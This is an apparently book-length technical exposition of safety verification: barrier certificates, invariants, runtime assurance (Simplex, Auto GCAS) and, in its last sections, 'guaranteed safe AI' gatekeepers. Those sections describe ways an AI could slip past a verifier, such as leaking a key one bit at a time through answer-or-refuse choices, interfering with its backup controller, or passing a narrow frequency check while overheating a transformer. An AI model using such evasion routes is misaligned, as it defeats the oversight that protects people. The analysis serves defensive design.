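A *barrier certificate* describes the invariant set by a formula instead of a list of faces. For a system in continuous time, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, give three conditions on a smooth function B:

- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative at every starting state.
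- Wherever B is exactly zero, B decreases as the system moves.

The system starts where B is at most zero. It would have to cross the surface B = 0 from below to reach an unsafe state, and the third condition makes that impossible.

For the continuous cart, x′ = 0.2x + u + w, the function B = x² − 0.81 works with the same feedback rule. B is −0.81 at the start, at least 3.19 outside the safe range, and zero at x = 0.9 and x = −0.9. At x = 0.9 the cart's velocity is at most 0.18 − 0.3 + 0.1 = −0.02, so it moves back towards the top even under the worst gust. The same holds at x = −0.9 by symmetry, so checking these two points proves safety for all time. In discrete time the check must cover the whole set where B ≤ 0, because a single step could jump past the points where B = 0.

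If the dynamics are polynomial, the engineer can choose a polynomial form for B and use sum-of-squares programming to find the coefficients. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) note that the engineer has to choose the polynomial's terms carefully. Including all of them soon becomes impractical, because a polynomial of degree 4 has 1,001 coefficients with ten variables and 316,251 with fifty. Kranzlmüller and colleagues add that numerical optimisers leave small errors, so the result still needs a formal check.

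### Neural certificates

A neural network can represent B when no simple polynomial works. The usual way to train it is the cycle that Solanki and colleagues used for value functions. A solver looks for violations, the network trains on the ones it finds, and the cycle repeats until the solver proves that none remain.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues combine training and checking. At each training step, their program uses zonotopes to enclose the network's output over the entire starting and unsafe sets. To cover the surface B = 0, it splits the state space into small zonotopes and discards every one on which B cannot be zero. It then bounds the change of B on each remaining zonotope. The training penalty is zero only if all three conditions hold over these whole sets, so the conditions are proved once training brings the penalty to zero.

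They tested it on 13 problems with two to nine variables, repeating each ten times, and it succeeded every time. The times below are for three versions of one linear problem. FOSSIL and SynNBC alternate between training and checking, while PRoTECT uses sum-of-squares:

| Variables | Set-based training | FOSSIL | SynNBC | PRoTECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 s | 9.9 s | 11.6 s | 0.8 s |
| 6 | 3.1 s | 12.2 s, 7 of 10 runs succeeded | 6.3 s | 7.7 s |
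| 8 | 1.0 s | 47.7 s, 8 of 10 runs succeeded | 25.6 s | 67.8 s |

FOSSIL was much faster on a two-variable problem with an exponential term, taking 0.1 seconds while the new method took 19. The new method's results also depend on its settings. On the same problem, it never produced a certificate with a single-layer network, however finely the program split the state space.

These certificates apply to systems whose controller is already fixed. A *control barrier function* requires only that each state in the set has an allowed control that keeps the system in the set. Engineers can use it as a safety filter during operation. Vertovec and colleagues explain that checking a trained function is the bottleneck, because SMT solvers scale poorly to large networks. They bound the network, its gradient and the dynamics between linear functions on small pieces of the state space, and split a piece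 further when the bounds are inconclusive. The method never accepts an invalid function, though it may reject a valid one, and it handled larger networks than SMT solvers could.

### Certificates with thousands of variables

Much larger proofs are possible when a system is *monotone*, meaning that raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. The standard model of motorway traffic is monotone because adding cars now never reduces the number of cars later. In such a system, the run that starts highest and gets the highest disturbances stays above all the others, so a program can bound a whole box of states from above by simulating only its top corner with those disturbances.

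Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use this to train neural certificates for systems they can simulate but have no equations for. They assume that raising a variable never makes an unsafe state safe, which suits limits on traffic density or drug concentration. Under that assumption they proved that the system is safe exactly when a monotone certificate exists, so the search can ignore all other functions. Some of their results:

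| System | Variables | Simulator queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | 151,001 | 9 minutes |
| Interacting populations | 2,000 | 2,301 | 1 minute |
| Ribosomes moving along RNA | 500 | 8,001 | 62 minutes |
| Oscillators connected like a power grid | 13,659 | 13,666 | 13 minutes |

Two general-purpose methods failed on all four, and also failed to finish within 12 hours on a population model with three variables. The certificates can also use k-induction, which reduces the number of boxes. The traffic proof used k = 50,000.

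The guarantee holds only if the system is monotone, and we have to establish monotonicity from knowledge of the physics, not from the simulator queries. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. But the embedding can add slack, as splitting 1 − |x − 1| into increasing functions did.

### Why invariants are hard to find

No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every program with loops, as *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) notes. The circuits and models above avoid this limit because they are finite or because the engineer restricts the form of the certificate, but the search can still take too long to be practical.

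An invariant must be weak enough to be true and strong enough to prove safety, and most true facts about a system don't help. For instance, the counter never reaches 6, but a proof must also rule out 5. A counterexample to induction shows one state that the invariant must exclude, but not which relationship between the variables excludes it.

The relationship may also be hard to express. *Agentic-IC3* (Fan, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two registers that always hold the same number. This is one short equation in a language of whole numbers, but a tool that works with single bits needs two lemmas per bit, or 128 for a pair of 64-bit registers. It has to discover each lemma separately, with no indication that they belong together.

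### What language models have added

People who understand a design can often guess the right invariant from its purpose. Language models can now make many of these guesses too. A solver checks every guess, so a wrong one cannot make the proof unsound.

In the simplest arrangement, the model reads a program and proposes an invariant, the solver checks it, and the model tries again if the check fails. *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) used this arrangement with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini and solved every problem in Code2Inv, a standard collection of small programs. *Quokka* (2025) examines whether more elaborate arrangements are still needed as models improve.

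Other researchers have combined language models with IC3. *CIll* (2026) uses counterexamples to induction to guide a language model in proposing invariants for hardware, and *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) does similar work for protocols that coordinate several computers. In *IC3-Evolve* (2026), a language model rewrites IC3's rules of thumb before the tool is used. The improved tool must still supply an invariant for every circuit it declares safe.

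Fan and colleagues give the model a larger role. Their agent reads the circuit's source code and proposes lemmas while IC3 is running. In one example, two copies of a controller receive a secret input that may differ between them, and the property to prove is that both always finish at the same time, so that timing cannot reveal the secret. Conventional IC3 finds a state in which one copy is done and the other is still working, and excludes it with a lemma about one bit of the first copy, but that lemma is true only for the first step. The agent instead proposes that both copies are always in the same state, which explains why the bad state is impossible.

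The agent can also define a new quantity and see its value in later counterexamples. For example, two counters may vary from state to state while their sum is always 8, which is much easier to notice when the sum has its own column. The agent can abandon an unproductive lemma as well. Without that option, the proof for one processor took 28 minutes instead of 3.

They compared the system, running GPT-5.6 Sol, with rIC3 and with A-IC3, which uses machine learning to choose between conventional strategies. Each tool had one processor core and one hour per problem. A selection of the results:

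| Problem | rIC3 | A-IC3 | Agentic-IC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 3 s | 3 s | 21 s |
| Cache | 199 s | 136 s | 82 s |
| Floating-point adder | 531 s | 210 s | 153 s |
| Floating-point divider | no result | no result | 513 s |
| PicoRV32 processor, program counter | no result | no result | 42 s |
| PicoRV32 processor, subtraction | no result | no result | no result |
| Solved, out of 14 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

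Fan and colleagues mostly chose problems that are hard for conventional IC3, so the totals are weak evidence about ordinary circuits. The four problems that only the agent solved still count as new results, because the solver checked each proof. About 87% of the time on the solved problems was spent waiting for the model's answers, so faster models would directly shorten the runs. All four unsolved problems concern processors. In the subtraction problem, the agent kept confusing values that belonged to different instructions, because the lemmas could refer only to the circuit's present state, not its history.

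### When no invariant set exists

A better search cannot find an invariant that does not exist. Whether one exists depends on how the disturbance compares with the system's ability to recover. For the cart with the rule u = −0.7x, limited to 0.3, the inductive half-widths are:

| Largest gust | Smallest inductive half-width | Largest inductive half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
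| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.214 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.22 | none | none |

Stronger gusts raise the smallest value, because errors grow larger before the feedback balances them. They also lower the largest value, because less of the push is left to hold the cart on the slope. As in tube planning, a better rule raises the limit to 0.25, and no controller has an invariant set beyond that.

Even a tiny disturbance can make the induction fail if nothing ever corrects it. Suppose a clock can gain or lose up to a microsecond every second. Whatever the limit on its total error, a clock at that limit can exceed it by a microsecond one second later, so no limit is inductive. The clock needs an occasional correction from outside. Normally distributed gusts cause a similar problem. They have no upper limit, so for any bounded set, some gust is strong enough to carry the cart out.

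A disturbance that grows with time removes the invariant set even if it starts small. Suppose the largest possible gust on the cart starts at 0.1 and grows by 1% per step. It passes 0.25 after 93 steps, and by step 112 the gusts can force the cart out of the safe range whatever the controller does. A proof with a fixed horizon can show that the cart is safe for 111 steps, but no proof of safety for all time exists.

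Some machines also use up a resource that they need to stay safe. A hovering drone's battery loses charge at every step, so no set of hovering states is invariant. An invariant set must include states in which the drone has landed, and the engineer has to prove that the drone can always land before the battery runs out.

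## Backup controllers that shorten the horizon to be proved

If a drone can always land before its battery runs out, it is safe however long its mission lasts. To prove this, it is enough to show at each step that the drone can still land after its next action, which doesn't require predicting the whole mission. The simple controller that would carry out the landing is called the *backup controller*.

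With a backup controller, each proof covers only one control step plus the time the backup takes. A car that drives at 20 metres per second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in 2.5 seconds, so each check covers one control step plus 2.5 seconds, even on a journey of several hours.

### The Simplex architecture

Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan described the standard form of this design, the *Simplex architecture*, in 1998. The *main controller* does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe. It may be a neural network, a complicated optimiser or a human pilot. The *backup controller* is simpler and has a safety proof, and a *switch* hands control to it while recovery is still possible. Engineers call this and similar methods *runtime assurance*, and some AI safety proposals borrow the design.

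In the scalar example, the backup is the rule u = −0.7x, limited to pushes of 0.3, which can hold the cart within 1 of the top forever. Like the value-function filter, the switch allows a push u from the main controller only if

|1.2x + u| + 0.1 ≤ 1.

Suppose the cart is at 0.8 and the main controller proposes no push. The worst next position is 1.06, so the switch rejects the proposal. The backup pushes with 0.3 towards the top, and the cart ends up between 0.56 and 0.76.

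This check covers only the next step, but it keeps the cart safe indefinitely. If the main controller's push passes, the next position is within 1. If it fails, the backup acts and keeps the cart in that range. Checking only against the safety limit of 2 would let the cart reach positions such as x = 1.5, from which it can't be kept within the limit.

The engineer knows the cart's whole safe set in advance. For a complicated machine, it is often easier to find a small safe set and simulate the backup during operation to check whether it reaches that set, as Auto GCAS does for fighter aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe a trade-off between the size of the known set and the length of the simulation. Suppose the engineer has proved only that the backup can hold the cart within 0.25 of the top. With no simulation, the switch can accept only pushes whose worst next position is within 0.25.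 Simulating the backup under the worst gusts raises this limit to 0.65 with five steps, 0.86 with ten, and 0.98 with twenty.

### Black-Box Simplex

The proven backup is usually the hardest part to build. For linear systems with linear limits, standard optimisation can produce both the backup and the switch, but there is no direct method for nonlinear systems. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to prove the backup safe in advance by checking each plan the backup proposes and always keeping the last plan that passed.

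A plan is a *permanently safe* sequence of commands if the machine stays within its limits while carrying it out, and continues to do so if it repeats the last command forever. This must hold for every allowed disturbance. The machine starts with one such sequence in storage, and each step runs as follows:

1. The main controller proposes one command.
2. The backup proposes a sequence that begins with that command and then leads to safety.
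3. A program called the *decision module* checks the sequence. If it is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the stored sequence stays.
4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored sequence and deletes it, unless it is the only one left.

The safety proof is by induction. The stored command sequence is permanently safe at the start. After the machine carries out the first command, the remaining sequence is permanently safe from the next state, whatever the disturbance was. The decision module replaces the stored sequence only with another permanently safe one, so the machine always has a safe plan, even if both controllers produce nonsense. The shifted plan in receding-horizon planning works in the same way, but here the plan can come from any source.

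A sequence that avoids obstacles for ten seconds but leaves a car speeding towards a wall is not permanently safe, so the sequence must end in a state that can be kept safe. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over and stop, a drone could land, and a group of aircraft could fly in non-intersecting circles until a person intervenes.

No fixed sequence of pushes keeps the cart safe forever, because gusts and the slope eventually carry it away unless it reacts to them. The cart would have to store a feedback rule instead. Mehmood and colleagues allow for this by suggesting that a sequence could end where a locally stable controller can take over.

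A decision module that rejected every new sequence would also satisfy the safety theorem, but the machine would never do its job. A second theorem therefore gives conditions for *transparency*, which means that the main controller's command is always the one carried out:

- Every command from the main controller is *recoverable*, meaning that a permanently safe sequence exists afterwards.
- The backup always finds a permanently safe sequence beginning with that command if there is one.
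- The decision module accepts every permanently safe sequence.

Real components rarely meet the last two conditions exactly. When they fall short, the backup controller takes over from the main controller more often than necessary, but the machine remains safe.

### Tests with robots and F-16s

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in two simulations. In the first, robots start on a circle of radius 10 and must cross to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. Both controllers optimise ten steps ahead, and the experimenters cut their computation short to make them unreliable. With seven robots, the backup proposed crossing paths at step 11, but the decision module rejected the proposal and the stored sequence brought the robots to safety. With twelve robots, the module rejected proposals ten times, yet every robot reached its target and no two came closer than 1.724.

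The decision module treats a robot sequence as permanently safe if the robots keep their distance while carrying it out and the straight lines along which they then coast don't cross. This final condition is slightly too weak, because two robots travelling in opposite directions along parallel lines one unit apart never cross paths but pass too close. Requiring that no pair is getting closer at the end would be enough, since two objects with constant velocities that aren't getting closer never will.

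The second simulation used a detailed F-16 model with 16 variables per aircraft. The aircraft start evenly spaced around a circle, and the main controller flies them all straight through the centre. The backup consists of neural networks that compress the lookup table of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had mainly analysed encounters between two aircraft. The decision module required a separation of 1,500 feet, three times the distance that counts as a near mid-air collision:

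| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 7 | 277 ft | at least 1,500 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were also safe, but they sent the aircraft on much longer detours. The fifteen aircraft flew in a pattern like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

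These results hold for the simulated aircraft. The check was an ordinary simulation without wind, and it assumed that the aircraft would fly straight and level after the sequence ended. For real aircraft, the 1,000 feet added to the near-collision distance would have to cover wind, model error and measurement error.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The best-known runtime assurance system in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It prevents crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground, often because the pilot is unconscious or disoriented. The US Air Force had 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people, according to *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012).

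Doby (2014) explains in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* that the system compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues add that the F-16 version has only this manoeuvre, with a 5 g pull. The system keeps predicting the path the manoeuvre would take and starts the manoeuvre when that path meets the terrain plus a safety margin.

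In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS took over and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) quotes a newer count from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Israel is about to install the system on its F-16s. The F-35 received it in 2019, and Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, expects it to protect more than 3,200 F-35s eventually. The US Navy will also install it on two types of carrier aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install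 Auto GCAS*.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot predicted that a single unnecessary pull-up would lead most of them to do so. The designers therefore made the system wait until an alert pilot would already have acted. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that pilots would not object to a recovery that began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the Arizona dive, the aircraft was descending at more than 900 feet per second, a rate at which it would lose more than 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

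The evidence for Auto GCAS is strong, but it is not a worst-case proof. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups in testing without a failure. If later pull-ups resemble those tests, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 560 will fail. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of the F-16 deaths caused by flying into terrain. Auto GCAS also doesn't bring the aircraft to a permanently safe state, because it returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain and might have to act again if the pilot were still unconscious.

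### Checking a certificate during operation

Runtime checks can also help when a safety certificate is too large to verify in advance. A barrier certificate has to satisfy its conditions over the whole state space, but a runtime check only has to cover the tiny part that the machine visits. With 100 grid points per variable, a six-variable space has 10¹² points to check, while a single path through it needs only about 100 at the same spacing.

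*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that checks a neural certificate only where the machine may soon go. At every observation, the monitor computes an over-approximation of the states the machine can reach within a short horizon. This requires the limits on the control, but not the details of how the controller works. The monitor then checks the certificate's conditions in that region and triggers a fail-safe response if they don't hold.

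Suppose the monitor observes the machine every ε seconds and the fail-safe response needs h seconds of warning. For this approach to be sound, each check must cover the next h + 2ε seconds and finish within ε seconds. One extra ε covers the computation, and the other covers the wait for the next result.

The monitor's test case was a simulated satellite approaching another one, with six state variables and four neural certificates. A conventional verifier proved the two smallest certificates correct in 50 and 253 seconds. It found an error in the largest, which had 16 layers, and reached no result on an eight-layer one within two hours. The monitor found violations in both of the larger certificates. For the 16-layer certificate, it reported violations on 5 of 323 simulated runs with a 4-second lookahead and on 181 with a 20-second lookahead.

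A longer lookahead gives an earlier warning, but it also flags flaws in places the satellite may never visit. A successful check also guarantees less than one in Black-Box Simplex. It shows that the certificate holds for the next few seconds, but the next check may fail, and the monitor has no stored plan to fall back on. If that happens, safety depends on a fail-safe response that works from wherever the machine is. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that this response may come too late if the machine is already close to leaving the certified region.

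### When the check does not finish in time

A runtime check is useful only if the computer can finish it before the next decision:

| System | Type of check | Time needed | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 robots, 28 variables | Reachable sets with zonotopes | 2 ms | 300 ms |
| Satellite, 6 variables | Certificate, looking up to 20 s ahead | under 16 ms on average | 100 ms |
| 15 F-16s, 240 variables | Simulation of 30 s of flight | about 8 s | 2 s |

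The computation for the robots leaves plenty of time because their equations are linear. The figure for the F-16s is based on Mehmood and colleagues' report that their laptop simulated one aircraft 55 times faster than real time, and it assumes that the laptop simulates the aircraft one after another. Faster code or several processors could close this gap, but computing reachable sets for 240 variables with nonlinear dynamics would take far more work than simulation.

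In Black-Box Simplex, a check that runs out of time counts as a rejection, and the machine follows its stored sequence. If later checks finish in time, the main controller can regain control. If they keep failing, the machine completes the sequence and stays in its safe end state. A car with a slow computer may therefore end up parked at the roadside, but the delay can't make it crash.

The certificate monitor has no such protection. Its guarantee requires every check to finish on time, and an average of 16 milliseconds doesn't rule out an occasional check that takes more than 100 milliseconds. Checks take longest near the edge of the certified region, where a late answer is most dangerous. Henzinger and colleagues suggest running several checks in parallel and extending the lookahead to cover the delay. A simpler precaution is to treat a late check as a failed one, which works as long as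 the lookahead leaves enough time for the fail-safe response.

### How backup designs fail

The most basic problem is the lack of a safe end state. A car that stops in a motorway lane is not safe, and an aircraft can't circle after its fuel runs out. A spacecraft can coast in a safe orbit, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that a set of such orbits may have no volume, so the slightest disturbance pushes the spacecraft out of it and the backup has to keep correcting the orbit. Similarly, the robots' plan of coasting forever is not safe under disturbances. To time the check, Mehmood and colleagues allowed each velocity component to change by up to 0.02 per step. Within 100 steps, or 30 seconds, such changes could stop a robot moving at top speed and then send it back towards the others.

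Backups can also conflict with each other. Pulling up to avoid the ground may put an aircraft in the path of another. Weber describes a combined system that handles both dangers, and Hobbs and colleagues note that this gives better manoeuvres but costs more and takes longer to develop.

A second problem is shared faults. Black-Box Simplex tolerates mistakes by both controllers, but not a wrong measurement that also reaches the decision module. Suppose the cart's sensor reads 0.2 too low. When the cart is at 1.1, the switch receives 0.9 and calculates that the backup can still recover. But at 1.1 the worst gusts can carry the cart out of the safe range, however hard the backup pushes. Auto GCAS has separate hardware and software tests for such faults, because a failed navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. It does not act if a subsystem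 it depends on has failed. Mehmood and colleagues recommend running the unproven controllers on separate hardware, so that a crash in one can't stop the decision module.

A wrong model can make an unsafe plan pass the check, and the risk rises with the length of the simulated recovery, so engineers usually add a margin. If the cart's switch uses a limit of 0.9 instead of 1, a single gust of 0.2, twice the assumed maximum, leaves the cart no further out than 1. The backup can still hold it there if later gusts stay within 0.1. A series of stronger gusts would exceed this margin.

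Late detection can remove most of the range in which the main controller can safely stay in charge. The cart's switch normally checks each push before the cart carries it out. If the switch measures only the position, its limit must allow for the main controller pushing outward at full strength, so it must hand over once the cart is more than 0.5 from the top. If the handover also takes effect one step late, the limit falls to 0.08. With a delay of two steps, the main controller can't safely be left in charge at any position.

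Finally, *frequent switching* can make a safe machine useless. Suppose the main controller always pushes the cart outward with full strength in still air. The switch then alternates between full pushes in opposite directions every few steps. In a real machine, this wears out the actuators and makes the ride unpleasant. Hobbs and colleagues describe a *latched* switch, which keeps the backup in control until the machine meets a separate release condition, such as the cart returning to within 0.25 of the top. This reduces switching but leaves the main controller in control for less time. Another option is to change the proposed command only as much as the check requires.

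## Whether short guarantees can prevent long-horizon harms from AI

A backup controller reduces a proof about a whole mission to a series of proofs about the next few seconds. Some AI safety researchers hope to protect people from advanced AI in a similar way. An AI agent may work for months, and its actions may have effects for decades, so nobody can compute all the possible consequences. Researchers disagree about whether a series of short guarantees can replace that computation.

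### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the approach its name. A guaranteed safe AI system has three components:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The *safety specification* defines, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

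For the cart, the equation of motion is the world model, |x| ≤ 2 is the specification, and the reachability program is the verifier. The proposals for AI cover much more ambitious tasks, from translating software between programming languages to designing geoengineering that keeps the climate stable.

The verifier can check each of the AI's outputs before that output takes effect, as Black-Box Simplex checks each plan, so the AI can be a neural network that nobody understands. Researchers often call this arrangement a *gatekeeper*.

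Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give guarantees over long horizons, because the conditions an AI meets will drift away from those in the tests. Powerful AI will itself create some of the new conditions. Their definition therefore requires the world model to cover all the AI's future effects that matter to the specification.

### Finite deployments and the per-step bound

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest making verification easier by deploying an AI for a limited time. When that time is up, the AI shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. They also recommend monitoring for signs that the world model is wrong, and keeping a trustworthy backup because some systems, such as the controller of a moving car, can't be switched off safely.

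They give a simple formula for the effect of an imperfect model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an AI with a safety proof for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.0001, the guarantee weakens as follows:

| Steps | Guaranteed probability of safety |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 |

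The real probability of avoiding harm may be higher, because a wrong prediction doesn't always lead to harm. A guarantee of 0.99 over 10,000 steps needs an ε of about one in a million. As the horizon grows, ε has to shrink only in inverse proportion to it, whereas the worst-case error bound for an unstable system requires ε to shrink exponentially.

The formula also requires ε to hold at every step, regardless of what happened before. If ε is only the error rate at each step averaged across runs, the errors could all fall in different runs, and the guarantee drops to 1 − nε, which is zero at 10,000 steps. An ε measured on ordinary data may also be too low, because planners can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *Towards Safe World Models*, 2026).

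Verifying the AI repeatedly doesn't improve these figures by itself. A deployment of 100 steps has a guarantee of 0.99, but a hundred such deployments in a row have a guarantee of 0.37, the same as a single deployment of 10,000 steps. If the monitor and the backup prevent harm from 99% of model errors, regardless of what happened earlier, the rate of dangerous errors falls to one in a million per step, and the guarantee over 10,000 steps rises to 0.99.

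### The case for short guarantees

Supporters argue that even short guarantees would be very useful. A world model must be sound but need not be exact. If the danger is overheating, the model only has to show that the temperature stays below 50 degrees, which may not require detailed knowledge of the starting conditions. Where behaviour is hard to predict, as with people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model allow a set of behaviours and the verifier check all of them. Engineers already treat wind gusts and other drivers this way.

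Each new deployment can also start from fresh measurements, so uncertainty about the state doesn't have to build up across deployments. With a design like Black-Box Simplex, the verifier only has to show that the backup can still recover the system after the AI's next action. That condition is also much easier to define than "the AI does no harm".

Supporters consider the approach best suited to domains that scientists understand well and that chaos doesn't dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains. They don't expect it to produce a provably safe chatbot, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of harm. The approach therefore leaves out some harms that could develop over years, such as a chatbot gradually changing what its users believe.

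### Objections to the world model

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model for the most serious threats. Many of these threats involve human bodies and minds, for which nobody has complete equations. Even with the equations, nobody could measure a person's starting state in enough detail to predict what happens next.

The reply is that an over-approximation needs much less detail. To show that a virus can't infect people, a program might only need to prove that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell, rather than simulate a human body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but a method can be too cautious and still be sound. The guarantee would cover only human infection, so a virus that passed could still destroy crops.

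Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that someone still has to show that a world model matches reality. One example is a proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds considers such a proof far beyond present biology, which can't yet explain much of what is in the human body.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more modest version, a machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens. This requires reliably comparing sequences with a list, not modeling the body. But they also propose an AI that would check whether the risk from any given sequence stays below a set limit, and the objection applies fully to that proposal.

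A more general objection is that no over-approximation of such a complicated domain can be both sound and non-vacuous. If the model allows everything that people might do, some of those possibilities will be disastrous, and the proof will fail. Supporters reply that AI will soon help build much better models, and that a proof needs useful bounds only on the quantities in its specification. A working example would be more convincing than either argument, but the useful worst-case bounds described so far are for machines, circuits and other systems with well-understood rules. For a single driver, the range of possible positions was 87 metres long after four seconds.

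Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the objection that chaos makes an accurate model impossible. They point out that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This last argument is weak, because an AI can correct its plan as it goes and has to understand only the route it takes, while a safety proof has to cover every route to harm.

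Hatfield-Dodds also points out that an AI that only answers questions becomes an agent as soon as someone asks it for the best next action, carries that action out and asks again. A guarantee for each answer doesn't automatically cover the whole loop, which runs over a longer horizon.

### When short checks are enough

Short checks can protect a system forever if every approved action leaves a fallback that can keep the system safe permanently, and if the model includes the harm as a state so that the verifier can test for it. Without such a fallback, the cart at x = 1.5 passed three one-step checks and then had no safe push left.

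A power-grid controller can meet both conditions. Suppose a grid is safe while its frequency stays within 0.5 hertz of the target. An AI balances supply and demand, and its commands and changes in demand can together move the frequency by at most 0.1 hertz per second. The backup is a conventional controller that disconnects some customers if necessary. It takes two seconds to act, and can then return the frequency to the target and hold it there.

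If the AI makes one decision per second, each check has to cover three seconds, during which the frequency can move by 0.3 hertz. So the AI can keep control as long as the frequency is within 0.2 hertz of the target. The same reasoning applies at every check, so the guarantee holds however long the AI runs, even if nobody understands its decisions.

The guarantee still depends on the engineer's assumptions that the 0.1 hertz limit holds when a power station fails and that the AI cannot interfere with the backup. The proof also covers only frequency, so an AI that kept the frequency steady while overheating a transformer would pass every check until the engineer added the transformer's temperature to the state.

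### Information that nobody can take back

Suppose an AI research assistant might publish instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. Once people have copied them, restoring a backup or switching off the AI an hour later can't make them secret again, so the check has to prevent publication.

A short check can prevent long-term harm from information an AI releases if it can recognise the dangerous information. A program can search every message for a known secret file, although the AI might disguise it. New scientific results are harder to check because the harm depends on what readers do with them, perhaps years later. Limiting the length of a deployment limits how long the AI can act, but its actions can still have effects after the deployment ends. The world model has to predict those effects too, so the limit barely shortens the period it must cover.

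An engineer can reduce the risk by restricting what the AI can communicate. If the verifier accepts an answer only with a proof that it is the one correct answer, the AI can only give that answer or refuse, which leaves very little room to hide a message. Each choice between answering and refusing can still convey one bit, and 128 such choices are enough to leak a 128-bit encryption key. The correct answer may also be dangerous itself.

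### Harm that builds up in small steps

The leaked key is an example of harm from many individually acceptable steps. Suppose each action can do at most 1 unit of damage, and a total above 100 would be a disaster. If each deployment lasts ten actions, it can do at most 10 units of damage, so it passes a verifier that allows up to 20. After eleven deployments, the total can reach 110.

The solution is to include the running total of damage in the state. The check then has to cover only the next action, and the fallback is to stop acting. The AI may have to stop permanently after 100 actions. But if 5% of the accumulated damage heals at each step, the total follows the error recursion with L = 0.95 and never exceeds 1/0.05 = 20 units, so the AI can continue forever.

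Probabilities can add up in the same way. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, gives the example of a specification that limits the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. If the limit is 0.01% for each decision, 10,000 decisions could bring the probability of harm to 63%. The specification therefore needs to limit the total probability of harm, counted from the first decision.

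A running total works only for harm that someone can measure. Engineers can count emissions or lost money, but it is much harder to measure how far people have lost the ability to check an AI's work, or how much power has shifted to whoever controls it. Thousands of AI systems could also together do far more damage than anyone would accept, even if each stayed within its own limit.

Gradual change can also weaken the fallback. If the grid's fallback relies on human operators and they stop practising, it may work in the first year but fail in the tenth, even though every check of the AI's commands has passed. The engineer would have to include the operators' skill in the model or test the fallback regularly.

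### What the formal results rule out

Several theorems limit what any verifier can do. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever break safety rules that require it to accept correction and shutdown. For any computer program, one can build an agent that breaks these rules if and only if the program halts. A universal safety checker could therefore tell which programs halt, which no algorithm can do.

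Nayebi extends this result to existing proposals for supervising AI, such as debate between two AI systems, and concludes that no oversight method of finite power can certify safety over an unbounded horizon. The result applies to methods that must work for every agent, so an engineer can still prove that one particular system is safe forever, as with the cart, and can design systems to make such a proof possible.

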